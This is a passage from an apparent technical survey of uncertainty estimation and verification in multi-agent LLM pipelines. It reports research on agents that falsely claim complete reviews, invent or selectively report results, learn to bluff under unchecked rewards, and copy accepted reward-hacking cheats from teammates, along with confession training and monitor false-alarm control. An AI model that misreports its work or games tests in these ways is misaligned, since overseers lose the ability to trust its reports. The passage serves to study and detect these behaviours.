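Here b is a baseline from the receiver's own uncertainty, and σ turns the sum into a probability. For example, a tester that accepts the hypothesis "drug dosages" might have b = −1, δ₀ = −0.5 and δ₁ = 1.5. The proposer's risk was 0.05 for unit 12 and 0.64 for unit 47, so the tester's risk is 0.20 for unit 12 and 0.45 for unit 47, even though the agents exchange the same text in both cases. If the tester's reply shows that it rejected the hypothesis, δ₁ can be negative.

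Ganguly and colleagues compared this rule, which has two adjustments, with a version that learned a single free adjustment from the text. The two-adjustment rule had the higher AUROC in all 54 settings. In chains, using the risk accumulated over all earlier agents instead of only the previous agent's own uncertainty raised the average AUROC from 0.63 to 0.66.

These levels of discrimination are modest, and IE-Prop's advantage may not last as models improve. In chains built from the largest model tested (4 billion parameters), PropUQ-MAS ranked errors better than IE-Prop on all three question sets whenever the input came from token probabilities. IE-Prop also needs the receiver's finished output, so it can help decide which results to recheck but can't warn an agent before it acts.

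### Why agreement can be weak evidence

When failures tend to coincide, a chain of stages is more likely to succeed at every stage than if failures were independent, but asking several agents the same question helps less. If two agents are each right 90% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases when their errors are independent and in 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Suppose the developer asks three agents whether a unit responds to drug dosages. Each is right 80% of the time, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and all three agree. If the agents are independent, each vote multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds that they are right are 64 to 1. For a simple model of dependence, assume that with probability ρ all three copy the same judgement, and that otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two agents is then ρ:

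| Correlation ρ | All three right | All three wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 59.8% | 6.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 65.6% | 10.4% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

As agents' errors become more correlated, the agents agree unanimously more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. At a correlation of 0.3, unanimous answers are wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for independent agents.

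Measured correlations are at least this high. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* combined four open models from different developers with five prompting styles to make 20 agents. The agents answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, expert knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, either independently or after seeing one another's answers. The researchers then estimated how much each factor added to the correlation between two agents' errors:

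| Pair of agents | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Different models, no communication | 0.35 |
| Same model, no communication | 0.46 |
| Different models, debate | 0.47 |
| Different models, chain | 0.53 |
| Same model, chain | 0.64 |

In the debate, every agent saw all the other answers once and could revise its own, while in the chain, each agent saw the answers of all earlier agents. Giving two agents different prompting styles made almost no difference, so a panel of one model under several prompts is less diverse than it looks. The figure for sharing a model is uncertain because sharing one explained almost none of the overall variation. Part of the baseline of 0.35 may come from questions that are hard for every model.

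A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. If every pair among n agents has correlation ρ, their average vote is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. Twenty agents with a correlation of 0.35 are worth 2.6 independent ones, and with 0.53 they are worth 1.8. Beyond the first few, each additional agent costs as much to run as the earlier ones but adds very little information. Similarly, a verifier that shares the producer's blind spots adds less information than an independent one.

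### When agents see one another's answers

Communication changes individual answers in both directions. The researchers compared each agent's answer after communication with the answer it had given alone:

| Arrangement and questions | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, school mathematics | 5.9% | 54.7% | +5.9 |
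| Debate, expert knowledge | 19.2% | 20.2% | +4.2 |
| Chain, common misconceptions | 31.7% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Tree, common misconceptions | 30.5% | 7.5% | −0.3 |

In the tree, each pair of agents passed its answers up to a third agent, and this repeated until a single agent remained at the top. Communication worked well for school mathematics, perhaps because an agent can recognise a correct solution when it sees one. On questions about common misconceptions, the agents lost nearly a third of their right answers, but average accuracy hardly changed because few agents had been right to begin with. A developer who looked only at that average would have missed the change in how informative a vote was.

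Agents' stated confidence doesn't reveal the problem either, since, as described earlier, it can rise more when a discussion ends with a wrong answer than when it ends with a correct one. According to Lin and colleagues, one likely cause is that training on human preferences rewards agreement, so a model may give up a correct answer when someone confidently contradicts it.

The share of agents that back the winning answer can therefore understate or overstate the chance that the answer is correct. On school mathematics, agents that answered independently gave many different wrong answers, so the correct answer often won with a small share of the votes, and the vote share was too low. When agents in chains answered questions about common misconceptions, they converged on the same wrong answer, and the vote share was too high. Averaged over the five sets of questions, the vote share was better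 calibrated after a debate (ECE 0.15) than without communication (0.18), and slightly worse in chains (0.19).

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* introduces a correction called CAGE-CAL that compares what the agents said with and without communication. It works in four steps:

1. Run the agents on the question without communication, and again with it.
2. Build a network for each run. It links agents that tend to be right or wrong together on similar past questions, and groups those that share a model, a prompting style or an answer. The network for the second run also records who saw whose answers.
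3. Convert each network into a list of numbers with a trained encoder, and subtract one list from the other to represent the effect of communication.
4. Estimate the probability that the winning answer is correct from both lists and their difference.

| Source of the confidence figure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Vote share, best simple correction | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Separate model that judges the answers | 0.24 | 0.71 |
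| Same judge, told how the agents communicated | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.06 | 0.84 |

A simple correction to the vote share achieved nearly the same calibration, so the main benefit of CAGE-CAL is better discrimination. Most of that benefit comes from the run with communication. A version that used only that run reached an AUROC of 0.81, and adding the run without communication raised it by less than 0.01. For most developers, that gain would not justify running every agent twice.

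CAGE-CAL also requires many past questions with known answers. Its input includes which of the five sets a question came from, so some of its advantage may come from learning which kinds of question the agents usually get wrong. But its ECE rose only from 0.056 to 0.066 on arrangements absent from its training.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

The methods so far give estimates that may be wrong by an unknown amount. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α, no matter how poorly calibrated the model is.

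The developer starts with n past cases whose right answers are known and gives each a score that is high when the model rated the right answer unlikely, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

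With 99 past units and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new unit comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Suppose the threshold is 0.72, so the set includes every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.28. For unit 12, the set contains only "drug dosages". For unit 47, it contains all three hypotheses, so the tester would know which ones to tell apart.

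The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the method can do worse on some groups of cases. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) used conformal intervals to forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents from benchmarks, usage data and online opinion. The intervals contained the later score 80.4% of the time overall, close to the 80% target, but less than 75% of the time for five agents with volatile scores. Setting a separate threshold for volatile agents brought that group up to the target but made its intervals 22% wider on average.

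The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one could appear in any order with equal probability. Pipelines strain this assumption. It fails when an earlier stage changes, and steps within one run are not exchangeable because each depends on the ones before it. Gao and colleagues met the same problem when a company released a new version of an agent. Their remedy was adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the error rate αₜ used to set the interval after every outcome:

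αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next interval. After one release, the intervals widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed again over two days. The method restores only long-run average coverage, and it requires prompt feedback, which the developer would rarely have for a question such as what a unit responds to.

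### Guarantees across several stages

The guarantee for a whole pipeline is weaker than the guarantee for each stage. If three independent stages each return a set that contains the right answer 90% of the time, all three sets do so only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. A cautious solution is to divide the tolerated error among the stages. For ten stages and an overall target of 90%, each stage must reach 99%, which requires at least 99 past cases with known answers. This works however the stages depend on each other, but the sets may become too large to be useful.

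Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, avoids dividing the error by scoring the pipeline as a whole. All stages stay below a shared threshold exactly when the highest of their scores does:

(s₁ ≤ q and s₂ ≤ q and … and s_K ≤ q) is equivalent to max(s₁, …, s_K) ≤ q

The developer can therefore run the whole pipeline on past cases, keep only the highest score from each, and apply ordinary conformal prediction to those scores. This accounts for any dependence between stages, but it requires a known correct answer at every stage. The scores must also be on comparable scales, because otherwise a stage with generally high scores would set the threshold for all the others.

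The proof is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence that the method works in practice. On a three-stage system that finds names in news text, links them to database entries and classifies them, Kotte reports joint coverage of 96.4%, compared with 93.4% when dividing the error and 86.5% when treating the stages separately. However, the scores as Kotte defines them measure the model's confidence in its own predictions rather than in the right answers, so the percentages show how often that confidence was high enough, not how often the sets contained the right answers.

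Some stages pass on a measurement instead of a right or wrong answer. If two stages add errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the standard deviation of the total is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Gao and colleagues recommend reporting the combined standard deviation for independent errors together with the worst case, σ₁ + σ₂. For two agents with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.065, these are 0.072 and 0.096. If the errors are positively correlated, the true value lies between the two. If they are negatively correlated, the formula shows that the independent value is too high, and therefore conservative, although Gao and colleagues describe it as too low. They tested the two values only on simulated pipelines.

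### Guarantees for panels and for repeated checks

When agents work in parallel, the most useful guarantee is often about the answers the system accepts. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that lowers the confidence in a claim when its agents disagree about it. The system then uses past claims with known answers to choose a threshold that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. With a limit of 2%, it accepted 71.7% of the true claims, compared with 47.4% for a simpler baseline.

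Lowering confidence when agents disagree can't detect an error they all share, because they agree on it. The threshold still provides some protection because it is based on actual outcomes. If past panels were often unanimous and wrong, few claims will pass. This protection lasts only while shared errors remain about as common as they were in the past claims, and their frequency may change if the agents start to see one another's answers.

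False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks a run repeatedly. Suppose a monitor checks the tester's run at ten points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each. If the checks are independent, it will interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the runs that were going well. *E-valuator* (2025) found that recalibrating a monitor's scores did not keep false alarms below the chosen limit, because calibrated scores do not directly indicate how often a successful run will trigger an alarm.

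*E-valuator* uses a sequential test, which combines the evidence from all the checks so far. In the standard version, the monitor tracks how much more likely the scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm only when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the ratio must reach 20. If the ratio is exact, the false alarm rate stays within α however often the monitor checks. In practice the monitor has to estimate the ratio from past runs, and a rule of this kind exceeded the limit on two of three datasets. *E-valuator* stayed within it on every dataset tested.

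## Reports that misstate the work an agent did

Most of the methods so far assume that the evidence in a report is genuine. Suppose the tester reports that the unit was active on 34 of 40 dosage sentences, but according to the log, the tester ran only ten sentences and invented the other 30 results. Its stated confidence of 0.7 may also be wrong, but misreporting which tests it ran is the more serious fault.

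A calibration check can't detect this. If 60% of the proposer's hypotheses are right, a tester that runs no tests and always states 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, like Agent A in the earlier example. The 0.6 is only the proposer's track record, but the invented counts make it look like a test result, and a downstream agent may treat it as independent evidence.

### Claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how often agents report work they did not do. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks: a security audit and an infrastructure review of 100 files each, a decision on whether 221 files of payment software are ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan based on 519 documents from a software team. The prompts also asked the agents to explain how they scoped the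 review. Nothing was broken or missing, so every task was feasible.

An agent overclaims if its final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, whether or not it meant to deceive. Software counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result from the agent or its subagents. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

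Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: did not mention the gap | Incomplete runs: disclosed the gap |
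|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
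| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The criterion was lenient, since a file counted if the agent had read one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Agents that had read under a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the false claims did not come only from agents that had overlooked a file or two.

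Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four serious defects in each task, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. The share that agents missed depended on how much they had read:

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32% |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 58% |
| Incomplete, did not mention the gap | 42% |
| Incomplete, disclosed the gap | 77% |

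Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more. But without that admission, a reader has no reason to look for missed defects.

Delegation made reviews more thorough, but the remaining incomplete reviews were more often misleading. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, and either required or prohibited subagents:

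| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 87% | 97% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 81% | 94% |
| Misleading share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Delegation would therefore give a developer fewer misleading reports, but it doesn't make a claim of completeness more trustworthy when the review has gaps. One possible reason is that the orchestrator receives its subagents' summaries rather than their tool calls, so it may lack information about which files they skipped. The increase in misleading reports on incomplete runs came from the Claude models. The GPT models' reports on such runs were already misleading more than 90% of the time.

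These rates apply to demanding reviews and shouldn't be generalised to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence across many files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against it, although Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate.

### Omitted, invented and selected results

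Developers' own tests give a more favourable picture. In one Anthropic test, a model summarises a coding session in which tests failed and features were left unfinished. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's and 3.7% of Opus 4.8's. Anthropic also reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. However, it is more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when a system prompt asks it to and the harm seems low.

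Fable 5 did well on the summary test, but claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs. In the summary test, the failures are written in the session the model has to summarise, while in OverclaimBench the agent has to notice what is missing from its own work, such as a file it never opened.

Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how to look for such reports by comparing every statement about what was done or verified, such as "All builds and tests pass", with the session record.

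Agents also invent results when they can't obtain them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that some agents that met obstacles, such as a broken download tool, hid the failure or claimed to have completed operations they had not performed. Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, do this too. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, a team at the electronics company Oppo examined about 1,000 such reports and traced nearly 20% of the errors to invented content. One system reported an annual return of 30.2% over 20 years for an investment fund, although no such figure is public.

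A selected result is harder to detect because every number in the report can be true. Suppose a unit does not respond to dosages, but each set of test sentences has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. If the tester tries five independent sets and reports only the most favourable, the chance of reporting a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This is not overclaiming in OverclaimBench's sense, because the tester did run the set it reports, but the summariser needs to know about the other four.

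An agent can also leave out the fact that a result never arrived. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6-sol 100 logs in which a first query had returned data and a second, broader one had not. The user then asked a question that only the second query could answer. Rocchia compared the log alone with the log plus a request for honesty, and with a request to add a structured record that included a section for unresolved items:

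| Addition to the log | Did not mention the missing data | Mentioned it but answered with the old data | Said it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Structured record | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The last column is uncertain because the grading model's grades often didn't match a human check. Asking for honesty clearly made the model mention the problem more often, but it usually still gave the outdated answer.

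The structured record added almost nothing to the prose. In 70 of the 100 logs, the record stated that nothing remained open, and it never mentioned missing data that the prose had left out. The "Not checked" field in the hand-off report described earlier could fail in the same way. A specific question worked much better. When Rocchia asked the model whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs. All of those logs had missing data, so the test could not show how often the question would cause false alarms.

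### Why the report departs from the record

An agent may misreport its work because it loses track of it during a long run. This may happen when the run outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and the software drops or condenses earlier steps. Forgetting doesn't explain the OverclaimBench results well. The largest task took up 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, and the other tasks took up at most 27%, so the information was usually available, though the agent could still have overlooked it. Rocchia's logs were short enough for the model to identify the missing data whenever it was asked, so forgetting can't explain those omissions either.

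Another possible cause is that the agent describes what it planned or expected instead of what happened. Smyth and colleagues found some evidence of this when they gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In the reports where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step as it would correctly appear in the standard argument. It also claimed that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and described it from memory, but Smyth and colleagues treat this as an interpretation because the examples don't show how the model produced the reports.

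Training may also reward the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final message, admitting a gap can score lower than claiming to have finished. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, so the remedy may not have carried over to tasks that are possible but tedious. OverclaimBench can't test whether training caused the misleading reports, because it measures only finished models.

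### When acceptance pays more than accuracy

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if the score is all the agent gains from its report. Suppose the tester also earns a bonus B when the pipeline accepts its finding, and the pipeline accepts findings with a stated confidence of at least t. If the true probability p is below t, honesty forfeits the bonus. Stating t instead raises the expected Brier penalty by (t − p)², so exaggeration pays whenever

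(t − p)² < B, or p > t − √B

With the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example and a bonus of only 0.04, √B is 0.2. The tester then does best by reporting every finding with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 as exactly 0.8. A developer could learn from past outcomes that a reported 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7, but could no longer tell a finding at 0.62 from one at 0.78.

Counting the Brier penalty four times as heavily would halve the affected range, to between 0.7 and 0.8. Paying the tester the same whether or not the pipeline accepts its finding would remove the problem. The damage also depends on how the pipeline decides what to accept. If the expected bonus rises in proportion to stated confidence, as B · q, the tester does best by stating p + B/2. Subtracting B/2 then removes the exaggeration, as long as the stated figures stay below 1.

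The score can also be too weak an incentive to do the work. Suppose running the tests would improve the tester's expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15, the difference between Agents A and B. If running them brings a penalty of more than 0.09, perhaps because training discourages long runs, the tester gets more reward by skipping them and stating 0.6. That probability is honest, but the score does nothing to discourage the tester from claiming that it ran the tests, and an acceptance bonus gives it a reason to.

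Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show experimentally that such incentives can teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. It earns b for answering "correct", which the reward does not check. It earns r for answering "buggy" with an input on which the program fails, but only if a checker confirms the failure. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's examples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty pays better when

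pr / b > 1

For one model, p was 0.735 before training. With r = 1, bluffing would initially pay better for any b above 0.735.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions that covered logic problems, programs and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. In some runs slightly below it, the model also stayed honest, because training improved its examples before it began mostly bluffing. When the reward for honesty was very generous, at a ratio of 3, two code models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy.

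In one set of logic problems, a probe trained beforehand could still read the right answer from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff. The model still had the information, so better knowledge alone would not have fixed its reports. The experiments used small models and deliberately unchecked rewards. They show that rewards can cause bluffing, but not how much of the overclaiming in commercial agents comes from rewards.

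### How accepted cheating spreads between agents

An accepted result can also influence other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct solution would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counts as cheating. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In some of them, agents shared a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected.

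GPT-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid found that much of this increase came from one sentence in the teams' prompt, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When the prompt included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record when the prompt left it out.

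Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example was enough to change most models' behaviour:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Testing each agent alone would have missed most of the differences between these models, so developers should also test agents with the kind of shared record they will have when deployed.

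Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission to copy, and that the code itself shows a method that works. A rejection removes only the permission, so deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record is probably safer than leaving it there with a warning label, although Vaid did not compare the two directly.

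The effect also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated 70% of the time on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect.

Vaid then placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. After three more rounds, 30% of agents cheated if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings about the faulty test. In small teams, one warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with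 20% when the cheat was unlabelled.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may differ in other work. The three-agent pipeline could have a similar weakness if several testers shared a results file. If one tester invented activity values and the software accepted them because they were in the right format, later testers would see that made-up values pass.

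### Training a model to confess

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed rewarding a model's honesty separately from the acceptance of its answer in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, a further message prompts it to write a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession's score doesn't change the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward it gained from cheating and earns more by admitting it.

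The model might also learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, argues that confessing honestly is usually easier. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests for a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on the task. In the confession, a lie might again fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can also point to the exact line where it cheated. An honest confession earns more reward than a lie if the judge confirms such an admission more than half the time, which should be easy because the judge has only one specific claim to check.

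An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

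Barak and colleagues also compared the model's confessions before and after training, using tests unlike those it was trained on. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to state that its behavior had caused it to fail an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. The results varied between tests, and confessions seemed to get worse on one test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Most of those apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not state its motive.

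This works only if the reward stays separate. If a developer uses confessions to decide which results the pipeline accepts, and then trains the agent to get its results accepted, admitting a fault will again lower the agent's reward. Training a model to confess could also change how it does its main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model produces its answer.

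A confession can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The developer should therefore treat a confession as a reason to check the record, not as proof of what happened.

The main objection is that a model can confess only what it has noticed. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess honestly when they failed out of confusion than when they misbehaved intentionally. They also acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about. A tester that knowingly invented 30 results could admit it, but one that unknowingly read activity from the wrong layer would sincerely describe the test as sound in its confession.

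## Designing checks between automated stages

A pipeline needs verifiers to catch mistakes that an agent hasn't noticed. A verifier is a program, model or person that checks a result before the next stage uses it.

### What each kind of verifier establishes

A pass means something different for each kind of verifier:

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms | The formal statement may not be the intended one |
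| Tests and re-execution | The code works on the inputs tried, or the result comes out the same again | Other inputs may fail, and a rerun may repeat the original mistake |
| Comparison with the activity log | The agent did the work it reports | The work may not answer the question |
| A second model's judgement | Another model found no serious fault | Both models may overlook the same fault |
| A person's review | Someone who knows the purpose accepts the result | The person may lack the time or expertise to check everything |

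In the running example, comparing the tester's report with its log would expose 30 invented results, but it wouldn't show that the tester had read the wrong layer. Rerunning the tester's script would miss this error too, because the script would read the same layer again. Separately written code would probably catch it. None of these checks can settle whether a unit that responds to dosages makes a good alarm for medical advice, because that depends on what the developer wants.

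Mathematics has the strictest verifiers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems in October 2026 and withdrew three within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a single sign error had broken a central argument and a construction that two dependent papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, for example by repairing proofs and correcting claims.

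About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every logical step, so an argument that depends on a sign error normally fails. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

A Lean file contains a theorem's statement and its proof, and the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement. The statement may still differ from what its author meant, a danger that lecture notes from MIT (2026) call specification risk. Xena gives the example of a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the formal version false. This error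 would be discovered because no proof of a false statement should pass the kernel's check, but an error that made the statement easier to prove could go unnoticed.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but if a pipeline passed on only the label "checked in Lean", the next stage would probably treat the main theorem as checked. A verifier should therefore report the exact statement it checked.

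Checking a theorem's formal statement can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeds, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false.

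The kernel is also software, and in 2026 its developers fixed a soundness bug, which could have let an invalid proof pass. Such bugs matter most for proofs that nobody can read, such as the 17 million lines of Lean code that prove the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that, as a safeguard, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

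Verifying a conclusion doesn't validate the argument given for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, the model used the correct factors, and the code passed Lean's check.

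Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem holds, but the Lean code doesn't confirm every step of the written paper.

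A verifier that repairs what it checks should report the repair. If the verifier fixes the tester's faulty script before running it, reporting only a pass would credit the tester with a correct result. The error would also be missing from the track record the developer needs to correct the tester's confidence figures.

People can judge whether a result is the intended one, but they are slow. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge, and expert reviewers overturned one proof the company had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI's October release of manuscripts was 72 times as large. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 of them and found seven relevant, and only one came with a formal verification, Infobae reports. The mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced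 the Lean-verified papers first. A pipeline can likewise pass on checked results at once and hold back or label the rest.

### The arithmetic of a fallible verifier

Most verifiers sometimes reject true findings and accept false ones. Write π for the share of findings that are true before the check, s for the share of true findings that the verifier accepts, and f for the share of false findings that it accepts. Then

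P(true | accepted) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

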